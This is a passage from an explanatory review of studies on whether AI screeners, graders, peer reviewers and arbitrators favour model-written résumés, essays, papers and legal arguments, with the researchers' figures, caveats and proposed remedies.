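The regression adjusted for quality using features such as length, long words, emotional tone and pronouns, and how closely the summary matched the rest of the résumé. These are rough measures of quality, and they may also be part of what makes a text sound like a model's. If so, adjusting for them removes some of the preference the researchers wanted to measure. It is hard to say whether the adjusted figures are too high or too low.

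As a second check, Xu and colleagues recruited 18 annotators online, who each compared 30 pairs of summaries. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B consistently chose their own summaries over the applicants', even where the annotators thought the applicant's was better. But the annotators were choosing the summary that better represented the full résumé, which they could open, while the models were choosing the stronger candidate without seeing a résumé.

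That difference matters because the models' summaries included facts that the applicants' own summaries left out. In one published example, the applicant's summary mentions a friendly attitude, analytical ability and skill at solving network problems. GPT-4o's summary of the same résumé lists English and Twi, Microsoft Office, a degree from Ohio State University and work as a teacher, nursing aide, receptionist and cook. All of these details came from the résumé, but a judge that saw only the summaries had good reason to think that GPT-4o's described a stronger candidate.

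The researchers also ran a version that mostly avoids this problem. They gave each model the applicant's own summary and told it to improve the wording without adding or removing anything. The table shows the adjusted bias in both versions, calculated from the published regression coefficients.

| Judge | New summary written from the résumé | Applicant's summary polished |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 49% |
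| Llama 3.3 70B | 79% | 69% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 78% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 64% |
| GPT-4o mini | 68% | 54% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 67% | 63% |
| Mistral 7B | 28% | 26% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12% | 3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −1% | −6% |

GPT-4o's bias fell to 49%, or about 74% against 26%. The extra facts may therefore explain a good part of the main result for GPT-4o and Qwen, but much less of it for the other large models. Some models didn't fully follow the instruction. In the published example, the smallest Llama added "driving business growth" to the summary of someone who hadn't claimed it. GPT-4o changed only a few words of the same summary, so added claims are less likely to explain its remaining preference.

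The polished summaries are the better evidence, and six of the nine models still strongly preferred model-edited text there. A person who wrote a plain summary would have been at a real disadvantage with any of those six, at least when the summary was the only information the judge had.

### Own model or any model?

The 82% figure doesn't distinguish self-preference from a general preference for model-written text, so the researchers also had GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B each compare its own summaries with the others'. Converting the published gaps into shares shows how the two judges in each pair evaluated the same summaries.

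| Writers compared | Share for the first writer when it was the judge | Share for the first writer when the second was the judge |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o | 64.0% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | 72.5% | 49.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B | 84.5% | 53.4% |

In the first row, GPT-4o chose DeepSeek's summaries even more often than DeepSeek did, so DeepSeek's choices there don't suggest bias toward its own work. In the other two rows, the first writer won much more often when it was the judge, by 23 and 31 points. This could be self-preference, or the Llama judge may have hardly distinguished between the summaries, since its choices were close to an even split both times. Strong position bias would produce a near-even split when the order is random.

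After the adjustment for quality, DeepSeek still favored its own summaries, by 12% over GPT-4o's and 15.5% over Llama's. GPT-4o had no clear preference between its own summaries and Llama's, and favored DeepSeek's over its own. When the researchers used the human annotators' verdicts instead, they found no statistically significant self-preference in any pair, but the sample was too small to rule it out. For Llama against GPT-4o, the estimate was 13%, with a 95% confidence interval from −22% to 47%.

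In the polishing version, GPT-4o preferred both other models' summaries to its own, and so did the other two models. So an applicant would have done better using DeepSeek than GPT-4o, even if the employer used GPT-4o. This result fits a shared preference for model-written text better than a preference by each model for its own text, as does Żatuchin's reanalysis of the product and film descriptions.

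### Ten résumés for four places

To estimate how the preference might affect a shortlist, Xu and colleagues drew five applicants from one occupation and entered each twice, once with the original summary and once with the judge's version. The judge saw the ten summaries in random order and chose four. The researchers repeated this 30 times for each of 24 occupations with each of three judges, for a total of 2,160 shortlists. A judge with no preference should choose two of each kind on average.

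Applicants whose summaries were written by the AI judge were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, depending on the occupation. The advantage was largest in business jobs such as sales and accounting, and smallest in agriculture and automotive work.

The researchers give no formula for these percentages, and the size of the effect depends on how they were calculated. If 60% means that model-written summaries took 60% more places than human-written ones, the split was about 2.5 to 1.5 of the four places. If it is the difference between the two groups' shares of the places, as the 82% is, the split was 3.2 to 0.8.

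A real shortlist would probably show a smaller effect. Each applicant in the simulation competed against a copy with the same history and a different summary, so often only the wording separated them. Real applicants differ in experience, and a small preference for one kind of prose changes the result only when two applicants are closely matched. The judges also saw no job history to check the summaries against, and by late 2026 all of these models were at least a generation old.

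### An instruction and a vote

Xu and colleagues tried two remedies on the comparison between model and human summaries. First, they told the judge not to consider or infer whether a person or an AI had written the résumés. Second, they took a majority vote among the judge and the two small Llama models, which had shown little or no preference for their own text.

| Judge | Bias before | With the instruction | With the vote |
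|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 61% | 30% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79% | 30% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 60% | 29% |

The instruction is easy to add, and it made a large difference to Llama, but GPT-4o would still have chosen its own summary about 80% of the time. Given these figures, the instruction Ansari and colleagues gave all their judges may also have reduced the bias somewhat, although it clearly didn't remove it in their study either.

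The drop in bias overstates how well the vote works, because two extra voters choosing at random would also reduce it. At least one of them would agree with the main judge three times in four when it picked its own summary, and both would overrule it one time in four when it picked the applicant's. This would cut any bias exactly in half, taking GPT-4o's from 82% to 41%. The actual drop was larger, but that could happen if the small models often agreed with each other for an irrelevant reason, such as the order of the summaries. Order decided nearly all of the 3-billion-parameter Llama's verdicts in Yang and colleagues' test.

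Coin tosses would also halve a judge's preference for a better-qualified applicant. The researchers did not report whether the panel still picked the stronger candidate when there was one, which an employer would need to know before adopting the panel. A panel of capable judges from different developers would avoid this problem but would keep any preferences the judges share.

### Whole applications and newer models

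Pagan and colleagues ran a larger test in which eleven models wrote cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs, from primary school teacher to chief financial officer. Nine of the models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, then scored each candidate from 1 to 10 on the CV alone, the letter alone, and both together. Because all nine judges scored all eleven letters for the same candidate, it is easy to tell a letter that all the judges rated highly from one rated highly only by the model that wrote it.

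The judges mostly preferred the same writers. When they saw only the letter, their rankings of the eleven writers had an average correlation of 0.63. They scored letters by Gemini 3.5 Flash 0.45 points above their own average for the same candidate and letters by Llama 3.1 8B 0.53 points below it.

GPT-4o mini's letters show that a writer's success need not depend on its own preferences as a judge. All nine judges gave higher scores to letters that stayed close to the wording and subject of the job advertisement. GPT-4o mini's letters stayed closest, and it ranked second among the writers, at +0.44 points. Yet as a judge, it gave this closeness the least weight of the nine.

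Adding the CV shrank these differences to about a quarter of their size. The best writers, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash, then scored only 0.12 points above average, and GPT-4o mini lost its advantage. On the CV alone, candidates who suited the job well scored 2.25 points higher than those who suited it less well. A judge that can read a work history seems to rely mostly on it, which is a reason to doubt that the huge gaps between bare summaries would persist in full applications.

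Some self-preference remained when the CV was included. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored its own letters 0.22 points above its average, GPT-5 mini 0.19 and Gemini 3.5 Flash 0.14. The judges as a group also scored these writers' letters above average, and subtracting the group's average preference for each writer leaves 0.12, 0.07 and 0.02 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed no preference for its own letters.

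Small differences in score can still decide who makes a shortlist. Pagan and colleagues gave the 25 stronger and 25 weaker candidates for each job letters written by different models. In the worst combination, the stronger candidates used Llama 3.1 8B and the weaker ones used DeepSeek V3.2. This mismatch pushed about two of the 25 stronger candidates out of the top half, in addition to another two who dropped out of it through ordinary variation in the scores, even when everyone used the same model.

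Llama 3.1 8B and the other model at the bottom of the table are small enough to run on a laptop for free. The researchers think this puts people who can't pay for a better model at a disadvantage. But the two free models were also the smallest, so their letters may simply have been worse. The study had no letters by people and no human ratings of quality, and none of the candidates had really applied for the jobs.

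An employer can't easily solve the problem by choosing an unbiased model. Gemini 3.5 Flash was the judge most affected by the choice of writer when it saw only the letter, and the least affected when it also saw the CV. DeepSeek V3.2 was more affected when it also saw the CV.

Wording can also make a screener erratic without favoring anyone. For *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) created 102 fictional candidates for 17 occupations and presented each candidate's qualifications in five ways: as bullet points, with padding, as paragraphs, in AI-polished prose, and with the jumbled layout of a badly converted file. A program checked that the facts stayed the same. Six small open-weight models scored each résumé separately, and the researchers compared the scores in pairs.

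Changing the presentation altered 29% to 46% of the pairwise results, depending on the model. Some of these changes were from a tie to a win, so not all were reversals. The most accurate model, Llama 3.1 8B, gave the better candidate the higher score 78% of the time, but 30% of its results still changed. For one model that Chen and Xiao examined more closely, AI polish changed 40% of the results and a jumbled layout changed 47%. They counted changes in either direction, so their result is evidence of instability rather than a preference for polished prose.

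### When everyone rewrites

An applicant may gain an advantage by polishing a résumé, but not if everyone does it. Pappalardo (2026) simulated this in *Resume optimization with large language models disrupts candidate rankings in recruitment*, using real résumés and job advertisements from before ChatGPT. Three open-weight models rewrote the résumés up to ten times to fit the advertisements. Pappalardo then ranked the applicants by a score for how similar each résumé was to the advertisement. Many employers use such scores, which are simpler than a language model acting as judge.

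Rewriting made every résumé look like a better match and made the competing résumés more alike. In a pool of 20 applicants, one round of rewriting replaced more than half of the top five. A random shuffle of the pool would have replaced 75% of them on average.

Between 37% and 74% of the rewritten sentences contained material that the original résumé didn't support. Removing or replacing this material undid nearly all of the gain in similarity to the advertisement. But more than a third of the original top five still lost their places, so an employer who checked every claim would still get a different shortlist because of the wording.

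Pappalardo did not use an AI judge, but the result probably matters for AI judges too, because the nine models in the cover-letter study also rewarded closeness to the job advertisement more than any other feature. Neither study can show whether the original ranking was any good. If similarity scores were already a poor guide, rewriting may have replaced one arbitrary shortlist with another.

Data from real hiring suggest that employers who share a screening system tend to turn down the same people. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) describes a study of 4 million applications to 150 employers that all used one vendor's screening software. People who applied for several jobs were more likely to be turned down for all of them than if the decisions had been independent. Of those who applied for four, 10% got four rejections. The researchers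 found no such excess in an earlier experiment with 83,000 applications to large US firms, which did not focus on AI screening.

However, the vendor's software recommended applicants using its own predictive models, and the study doesn't show that writing style caused the repeated rejections. An applicant who lacked a commonly required qualification would also be rejected everywhere.

### Faces, voices and bookshelves

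Before chatbots, several vendors sold software that scored recorded job interviews partly on how the applicant looked and sounded. In 2021, journalists at the Bavarian public broadcaster tested a system from Retorio, a startup in Munich. According to Inverse's *A bookshelf in your job screening video makes you more hirable*, putting on glasses changed the personality assessment, and a bookshelf in the background helped the applicant. The test covered only one product, but the finding is damaging because neither glasses nor a bookshelf changes an applicant's personality.

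SHRM's *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening* reports that HireVue, one of the largest vendors, removed facial analysis in March 2020 and announced this in January 2021. By then EPIC, a US privacy group, had called the tools unproven, invasive and prone to bias in a complaint to the Federal Trade Commission.

HireVue said it dropped facial analysis because faces added little. Its chief data scientist told Fortune (2021) that nonverbal data usually contributed about 0.25% of a model's predictive power, and 4% for jobs with a lot of customer contact. The content of the answers mattered most. These are the company's own figures, and it had reason to play down a feature it was dropping. But they are consistent with research on lie detection, in which people who watched silent video did barely better than chance.

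EPIC (2021) noted that HireVue would continue to analyze speech, intonation and behavior, which carry similar risks of discrimination. Intonation varies with a speaker's accent and first language, and a stammer, deafness or autism can affect how a person speaks. A system that has learned what a good candidate usually sounds like could give these applicants lower scores for speaking differently. The tests with glasses and bookshelves don't measure that effect. HireVue's averages don't either, because a feature that adds almost nothing to a model's overall accuracy can still seriously harm a small group.

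Developers often train interview-scoring software to reproduce human raters' scores, so it can inherit the raters' preferences. *Integrating Psychometrics and Computing Perspectives on Bias and Fairness in Affective Computing* (2023) cites a mock-interview experiment by Muralidhar and colleagues in which an automated assessment often rated men substantially higher than women on professional and social skills. The researchers suspected that the human raters' stereotypes caused the gap. If interviewers favor people like themselves, a program trained on their ratings may also favor people who resemble the interviewers.

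### Interviews with an AI

Language models can now conduct job interviews. In a field experiment with 70,884 applications, Jabarian and Henkel found that, compared with applicants interviewed by a person, those interviewed by an AI were more likely to get an offer, start the job and still be in it 30 days later. Human recruiters evaluated the interviews in both groups, so the experiment suggests that an AI can ask useful questions but doesn't show which answers an AI would reward.

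Two other field experiments varied how the interview took place. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned more than 3,000 applicants to recorded audio or video interviews, live online interviews or a control group. In *Better Together* (2025), an AI asked applicants a fixed set of questions with follow-ups and wrote a report on their skills for the recruiter. Only about a quarter of those invited completed the 30-to-40-minute interview. Employers who rely on such reports would need to check who drops out as well as how the AI describes those who finish.

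These interview studies compared interview formats or changed an applicant's appearance. None varied how closely the answers resembled a model's, so none shows that applicants who speak like the model score higher. The résumé results make the effect plausible where a language model scores a transcript, because a transcript is also text. The effect might be weaker in interviews, since even well-prepared people rarely talk like a polished summary, and an interviewer can ask for details that a summary leaves out.

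A researcher could cheaply test whether AI judges favor interview answers that resemble their own writing by taking transcripts of real interviews, having a model reword the answers without adding facts, and giving both versions to several AI judges. To test systems that listen to audio, the researcher could record both versions in the same voice. Human experts would also have to rate the answers, because rewording may make an answer clearer and so deserving of a higher score.

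Resemblance also affects how applicants see the decision. MCML's *How Fair Does AI Seem in Job Interviews?* (2026) describes a study in which applicants mostly trusted the animated characters that interviewed them until they were rejected. After rejection, applicants who matched the character's gender or skin color felt the most unfairly treated. They may have expected better from someone who looked like them. The study was about perceived fairness, so it isn't evidence that the AI treated matching applicants differently.

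### What the law covers

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since February 2025. The European Commission's guidelines extend it to job candidates but limit it to inferences from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. An employer in the EU therefore may not use software that detects nervousness in an applicant's voice, but the ban doesn't stop a language model from marking down a transcript because the wording sounds hesitant.

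A separate part of the Act classifies automated hiring tools, including screening software, as high-risk and requires an assessment of whether they meet its standards. Pagan and colleagues argue that regulators could use this assessment to require tests of whether a screener favors text by particular models, but they note that current guidance doesn't address the issue.

In US law, the "four-fifths rule" is used to check for unequal results between protected groups, such as those defined by race or sex. It flags a hiring process that selects one group at less than 80% of the rate of the most successful group. The Stanford HAI article reports that applying the rule to each job separately showed that 26% of Black applicants and 15% of Asian applicants had applied for a position where the software's recommendations failed the test for their group. Pooling all the jobs hid these failures.

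A preference for model-written résumés would become a matter for discrimination law only if it disadvantaged a protected group more than others, and people who write their own résumés are not a protected group. Even a strong preference might not trigger the four-fifths rule, which flags a group's pass rate if it is less than 80% of the highest group's. Suppose a screener passes 50% of applicants with model-written résumés and 30% of equally qualified applicants without them. If 80% of one group and 40% of another use a model, the groups' pass rates are 46% and 38%. The second rate is 83% of the first, which is above the rule's threshold.

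Employers couldn't find the preference in their records either, because the records usually don't show who or what wrote a résumé. Several jurisdictions now require audits for demographic bias, but these could miss the preference for the same reason. To find it, an auditor would have to test the screener before the employer starts using it, with résumés that describe the same applicant in different words.

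## Essays and research papers

Like employers, teachers and journal editors who use AI graders risk giving model-written text a higher mark than a person would have given it. In a direct test, AI and human graders both mark model-written and human-written work without knowing who wrote it. As with the product descriptions, the relevant measure is how much more the AI grader favors model-written work than people do. This is the AI grader's average mark for model-written work minus its average for human-written work, less the same difference for human graders. The most striking result on AI grading comes from a study with only three of these four averages.

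### Nineteen perfect scores

In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026) tested AI graders on trial runs of Estonia's national essay exams. Two people had marked each of 764 essays by final-year students. The researchers had GPT-4.1 mark the essays with the official rubric, which has nine criteria worth 3 points each. They also had GPT-4.1 write 20 essays and mark them the same way.

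Nineteen of the 20 got the maximum of 27 points, and the other got 26. The student essays averaged 13.95 from the human graders and 18.2 from GPT-4.1. One human grader gave full marks to seven student essays and the other to two, but no essay got full marks from both.

No person marked GPT-4.1's essays, so there is no human score gap between them and the students' essays to compare with GPT-4.1's. GPT-4.1 gave its own essays 13 points more than people gave the students' essays, but it was also lenient toward the students, giving them 4.25 points more than people did. The remaining 8.75 points could come from better writing, self-preference, a taste for model-written text or some mixture. GPT-4.1 also had an advantage as a writer, because its instructions included the rubric rewritten as advice, while the students were working under time pressure in an exam that didn't count. Karjus and colleagues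 treat the result as a sign that the rubric describes qualities a model can reliably produce, not as a fair contest.

The human marks are also an imperfect standard. In the real 2024 exam, 8.5% of essays needed a third grader because the first two disagreed by more than 30%.

### Stories and feedback

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* reports all four averages. The researchers took 100 stories written by people on a Reddit writing forum and had five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, write 20 stories each. A group of 115 volunteers and an AI judge, Llama 3.3 70B, rated the stories from 1 to 5 on eleven qualities without knowing who had written them. The table shows the gaps for eight of these qualities, where a positive number means the models' stories scored higher.

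| Quality | People's gap | AI judge's gap |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | +0.15 | +0.70 |
| Fluency | +0.19 | +0.57 |
| Authenticity | +0.23 | +0.55 |
| Value | +0.18 | +0.35 |
| Originality | +0.05 | +0.32 |
| Surprise | −0.13 | +0.13 |
| Elaboration | +0.37 | +0.14 |
| Overall creativity | +0.11 | +0.10 |

For people, only the differences in authenticity and elaboration (richness of detail) were statistically significant. Averaged over all eleven qualities, the gap between scores for model-written and human-written stories was 0.14 points for people and 0.40 for the judge. The judge's preference may be larger than the scale could show. It gave every model-written story the maximum score for creativity, but its average for the human-written stories was 4.90, which left almost no room for a gap.

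*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* calls this self-preference, but Llama wrote none of the stories, so "a shared preference for model-written text" describes it better. The judge also tended to rate stories with lower perplexity as more novel, which is odd if novelty means departing from the expected.

The human comparison has some weaknesses. The two sets of stories answered different prompts, and each story got only about two human ratings. Most of the volunteers were native Italian speakers who could choose to read in Italian, and Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories. Some volunteers may therefore have read both sets in a model's prose, which would make the sets seem more alike.

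Merit and favoritism appeared together in a study of feedback on students' work. In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great*, Chen, Haldar and colleagues (2026) had nine teaching assistants and OpenAI's o1 comment on students' explanations of short pieces of code. Three researchers scored the comments from 0 to 10 without knowing who had written them. The average score was 8.50 for o1 and ranged from 5.97 to 9.63 for the teaching assistants, only two of whom beat o1.

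When o1 did the scoring, it gave its own comments higher scores than the researchers had, and the assistants' comments lower ones. Its comments were better than most assistants', but o1 exaggerated the difference. Some of the disagreement may come from different readings of the rubric, because the researchers had practiced together and o1 had only the written version. Because no other model wrote comments, the study can't distinguish a preference for o1's own comments from a preference for model-written text in general.

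### When people prefer the model's essays

Human readers can also give model-written essays much higher marks than student essays, as Park and Han found in *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026). Three undergraduates studying Korean language and literature marked 30 argumentative essays, each out of 100. School students wrote six of the essays, and four models, including GPT-4o, wrote the rest. The models' essays averaged 71.79 and the school students' essays 53.44. All three readers gave the models' essays higher marks on average.

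The readers were not completely blind to authorship. They had helped write the rubric after learning who had written an earlier set of essays, and they had to guess who wrote each essay while marking it. The gap was 24.75 points at elementary level and 8.63 at high-school level, but each level had only two student essays.

Human graders in this study scored AI-written essays higher than students' essays, but the study did not test an AI grader. Human graders would probably also have scored GPT-4.1's essays above many of the Estonian students' essays, though this study can't establish by how much.

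The 18.35-point gap came mostly from correctness and form. Spelling and related norms contributed 4.72 points and a suitably formal register 3.47, together 44.7% of the gap. The readers gave the models full marks for spelling every time. The students scored higher than the models' average on both creativity criteria and on natural Korean phrasing, but the readers agreed only weakly about these qualities, so this advantage is less certain.

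### What a rubric counts

A grader with no preference for model-written text will still give it higher marks if the rubric rewards what models do reliably. In the Estonian rubric, 12 of the 27 points are for content and its organization, and 15 are for vocabulary, sentence structure, spelling, punctuation and formatting. (The exam board gives content more weight in the final mark.) Suppose a teacher uses this rubric for homework, and two students make the same argument and each get 10 of the 12 content points. One has a chatbot correct the language and gets all the other 15 points, while the other works alone and gets 9, so their marks are 25 and 19.

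Clearer criteria reduce some kinds of self-preference, but they wouldn't close this gap. Whether the gap is unfair depends on what the mark is for. A language exam should reward correct language, provided the student produced it, but in a history essay the extra six points may have little to do with the student's understanding of history.

Giving language less weight would help only somewhat. Park and Han's rubric gave expression half its points, while the national framework it drew on gives it 10 of 45. But the models also led on content, by 15% of the available points, compared with 17% for expression. Their largest relative lead was in organization, at 36%. A rubric that rewards a clear introduction, complete paragraphs and smooth transitions suits models about as well as one that rewards spelling.

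An AI grader may reward the same qualities even when the rubric asks for something else. In the story study, people's creativity ratings were most closely related to qualities such as novelty, originality and surprise, while the AI judge's were most closely related to elaboration and unrelated to surprise. If a teacher adds a creativity criterion to balance the marks for polish, the AI grader may therefore use it to reward detail again.

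Widespread AI editing could make unedited essays stand out more. In *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (Inoshita, Omura and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5-mini rewrote 1,375 student essays under three sets of instructions. The essays' quality scores rose, but the variation in how they linked their ideas fell by 70% to 78%. If most of a class edits this way, a loosely organized essay with a good idea will look unusual as well as untidy. A GPT model also measured how the essays linked their ideas, so human readers might see less convergence.

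### Better essays, fewer offers

People may mark polished prose down if they suspect that a model wrote it. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) studied 7,462 applications to a US master's program in public policy from 2020 to 2025. The program banned applicants from using AI, but in the latest cycle the commercial detector GPTZero classified at least one essay as mainly AI-written for 56% of them. It flagged almost no applicants from before ChatGPT's release, so false alarms seem to be rare.

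To measure quality, the researchers had GPT-5-mini score each essay on seven criteria, including grammar, clarity, voice and leadership. Five admissions officers rated a sample of up to 100 essays, and the researchers chose the weights for the seven scores that best matched the officers' ratings. The combined score had a correlation of 0.70 with those ratings. Essay quality rose sharply after ChatGPT's release, mostly because grammar, style and clarity improved.

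GPT-5-mini scored the essays, so the improvement could reflect a bias toward AI-written text. The officers' ratings provide a partial check. If GPT-5-mini had greatly overrated AI-written essays, officers should have rated them clearly lower than human-written essays with the same quality score. But among essays that had the same score and aroused the same suspicion of AI use, officers' ratings of the two groups differed by only 0.02 points on a six-point scale. This check is not independent, because the researchers used the same officers' ratings to set the weights.

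The penalty came from admission decisions people made in 2023 and 2024. After adjusting for about 400 features of the applications, Isley and colleagues estimated that each AI-written essay lowered an applicant's chance of admission by 1.5 percentage points. When they also held essay quality constant, the estimate rose to 2.6 points. The average AI user submitted 2.3 such essays, so the estimated total penalty was about 3.5 points, or 6 with essay quality held constant. Unmeasured differences between applicants, such as how much care they took, may explain part of this penalty.

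The admissions office did not run essays through a detector, but its staff could partly recognize AI writing. Given one AI-written and one human-written essay, an officer would rate the AI essay as more likely to be AI-written about 70% of the time. Among essays of the same measured quality, marks fell by about 0.11 points for each step up a six-step scale of how strongly officers suspected AI use. Once the researchers accounted for suspicion, they found no clear difference in marks between AI-written and human-written essays.

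The penalty could fall on applicants who wrote their own essays. Of the essays that officers thought were more likely AI-written, GPTZero classified about a third as human-written. Half the essays in the test were AI-written, so in a pool where few applicants use AI, a larger share of the officers' suspicions would be wrong.

### Plain and second-language writers

A student who writes plainly or in a second language can lose marks with both human and AI graders. Students lose points under rubrics for errors and limited vocabulary, and an AI grader may also prefer fluent prose, as people often do. Park and Han cite a large study by Herbold and colleagues in which teachers rated ChatGPT's English essays above those of non-native students.

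These students also have the most to gain from using a model. In the latest admissions cycle, GPTZero flagged essays by 69% of international applicants, compared with 39% of domestic ones. International applicants' scores for grammar, style and clarity improved by about twice as much as domestic applicants' scores. To get that improvement, an international applicant would have had to break the ban and risk an officer's suspicion.

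None of these studies compared the marks AI graders gave first- and second-language writers whose arguments were equally good. The rubric's effect on second-language writers follows directly from what it counts, but it is only a reasonable guess that the AI grader penalizes them further.

Karjus and colleagues suggest pairing one human grader with one AI grader and having a human moderator settle large disagreements. This could catch a preference that only the AI has, but it would be less likely to catch one that people share, such as the Korean readers' preference for correct and well-organized essays.

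### AI reviewers and AI papers

*LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) simulated peer review with models writing both papers and reviews. The team took 100 real papers submitted to ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, and had DeepSeek models write 100 more on the same topics. Reviewers run by DeepSeek-R1 then scored all 200 from 1 to 10, and a paper needed an average of 6 to be accepted.

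The AI-written papers averaged 6.21 and the human ones 5.94. Many scores were close to 6, so this small difference had a large effect on acceptance rates, which were 78% for the AI-written papers and 49% for the human ones. The system predicted the experimental results in the AI-written papers instead of running the experiments.

DeepSeek models wrote and reviewed the papers, so the reviewers may have favored their own model family. But Li and colleagues found the same pattern when GPT-4o, Qwen3 and Gemini 2.5 reviewed the papers, which suggests a preference shared across model families. Human readers compared 15 pairs of papers and chose the human-written one 56.7% of the time and the AI-written one 33.3%. However, the researchers had picked the pairs with the largest score differences, where the AI reviewers were most likely to have made a mistake, so the result probably overstates how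 often people would disagree with the AI reviewers.

Changing only the wording gives better evidence. When a model polished 40% of the text of human papers without changing the content, their average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. That 0.25 increase is almost as large as the original difference between AI-written and human papers. Some of the increase may be deserved if the polished versions were easier to follow.

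Real conference reviews show much less favoritism. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) analyzed more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from three machine-learning conferences. It used vocabulary to estimate how much of each text a model had written, and counted texts above 15% as AI-assisted. At ICLR, scores in AI-assisted reviews were higher than those in other reviews by 0.25 points for ordinary papers and 0.63 points for AI-assisted papers.

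The difference of 0.38 shrank to 0.10 and was no longer statistically significant (*p* = 0.058) when the researchers compared reviews of the same paper. Their explanation for the apparent favoritism is that AI-assisted reviews are lenient toward weak papers, and AI-assisted papers are more often weak. This may not fully explain the difference, because a comparison between different papers of middling quality still found an extra advantage of about 0.5 points for AI-assisted ones.

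Sharma and colleagues also had GPT-4o review 540 of the ICLR papers without human help. It gave almost all of them a 6 or a 7. On average, its scores were higher than human reviewers' scores by 2.25 points for AI-assisted papers and 1.62 for the others, a difference of 0.63. A reviewer that gave every paper the same score would show an even larger difference, because human reviewers scored AI-assisted papers about one point lower on average. Among accepted papers, where human scores for the two groups were nearly equal, the difference was close to zero at all three conferences.

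Newer models also seem to be lenient or to use a narrow range of scores. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) reports that AI reviewers gave systematically higher ratings than people. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026), three models rated 300 submissions to ICLR 2026. They scored accepted papers above rejected ones but used less of the scale than people did. Human reviewers also gave higher scores to the papers chosen for talks than to those chosen for posters, but none of the models did.

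The simulation and the conference data may both be right, because they cover different papers. Models wrote the simulated papers from start to finish, whereas people wrote most of the conference papers and used a model for some of the text, so a preference for model-written text would be easier to detect in the simulation. GPT-4o's narrow range of scores could also have hidden a small preference in the conference data.

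ICML, another of the three conferences, decided to match authors and reviewers in 2026 partly by how much AI use they accept. If AI-assisted reviews favor AI-assisted papers, this matching would give those papers more favorable reviews. Even if AI-assisted reviews are just lenient toward weak papers, whether or not they are AI-assisted, weak AI-assisted papers would still be more likely to get a lenient reviewer.

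## Testimony and legal argument

The two sides in a legal dispute argue for opposite results, so any credit an AI evaluator gives one side for its writing hurts the other. The evaluator may also have to decide whether a witness is lying. AI already drafts decisions in some disputes, but research on how models respond to advocates and witnesses is at an early stage.

### The AI arbitrator

In arbitration, the parties to a dispute agree to accept a neutral arbitrator's decision instead of going to court. On November 3, 2025, the American Arbitration Association announced in *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* that its AI arbitrator was available for two-party construction disputes in which all the evidence is in documents and no hearing is needed. Both sides must opt in.

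The American Arbitration Association's software reviews the submissions, identifies the issues, summarizes the case and drafts an award, according to Gorer (2026) in *AI Arbitration*. The parties check that it has interpreted their submissions correctly, and a human arbitrator revises the draft if necessary and issues the award. The Association trained the software on more than 1,500 of its construction awards, according to Bloomberg Law's *American Arbitration Association Introduces AI Settlement Tool* (2025). In a fact sheet, the Association (2025) says that the software does not decide cases on its own and that it cuts costs by at least 35% and time by 20% to 25%.

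The Association said it would extend the service to other industries, larger claims and disputes with more than two parties. In early 2026 the service still handled only two-party construction cases, according to BriefGlance's *AAA's AI Arbitration Platform Wins Awards, Signals Shift in Dispute Resolution*. By then the Association had also introduced a "Resolution Simulator," which gives a single party a non-binding simulated decision.

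An advantage of working from documents is that nobody can misread a witness's face. An arbitrator who reviews the software's draft award should also catch visible errors, such as a wrong date or a misread contract. The arbitrator is less likely to catch a preference for one side's prose, because they don't see the award the software would have drafted if the other side had written better. Writing down a provisional decision before opening the draft would at least give the arbitrator something to compare it with.

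### How much the advocate matters

In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) measured how far a model's legal decisions depend on who argues the case. They used 15 appeals, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. At least one judge had dissented in each, so neither side was plainly right. GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as advocates, writing arguments of up to 300 words for both sides.

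Twenty AI judges, some of them the same model with different reasoning settings, then decided the cases. Each judge saw the facts and one argument per side, written by different advocates, and named the party that should win. The researchers assigned the advocates to the parties at random, so the merits of the cases should cancel out. For any two advocates, they calculated

persuadability = |*m*₁ − *m*₂| / (2*n*)

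Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the numbers of cases each advocate won, and *n* is the number of cases they argued. If one advocate wins 75 of 100 cases, persuadability is 50/200 = 0.25, which is how far the winner's share exceeds one half. A judge that ignored the arguments would score about zero.

On average, the stronger advocate won 58% to 70% of the time, depending on the judge. In each judge's most one-sided pairing, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, the stronger advocate won 63% to 91% of the time. The table shows win rates calculated from six judges' scores, along with the results of two follow-up tests. In one, the researchers reversed the order of the parties and their arguments. In the other, the judge first decided the case without any arguments and then, in a new prompt, saw only GPT-5.1's argument for the opposite result.

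| Judge | Stronger advocate wins, average | Most one-sided pairing | Verdict changed with the order | Verdict changed by a one-sided argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 in the follow-ups) | 61% | 67% | 11% | 7% |
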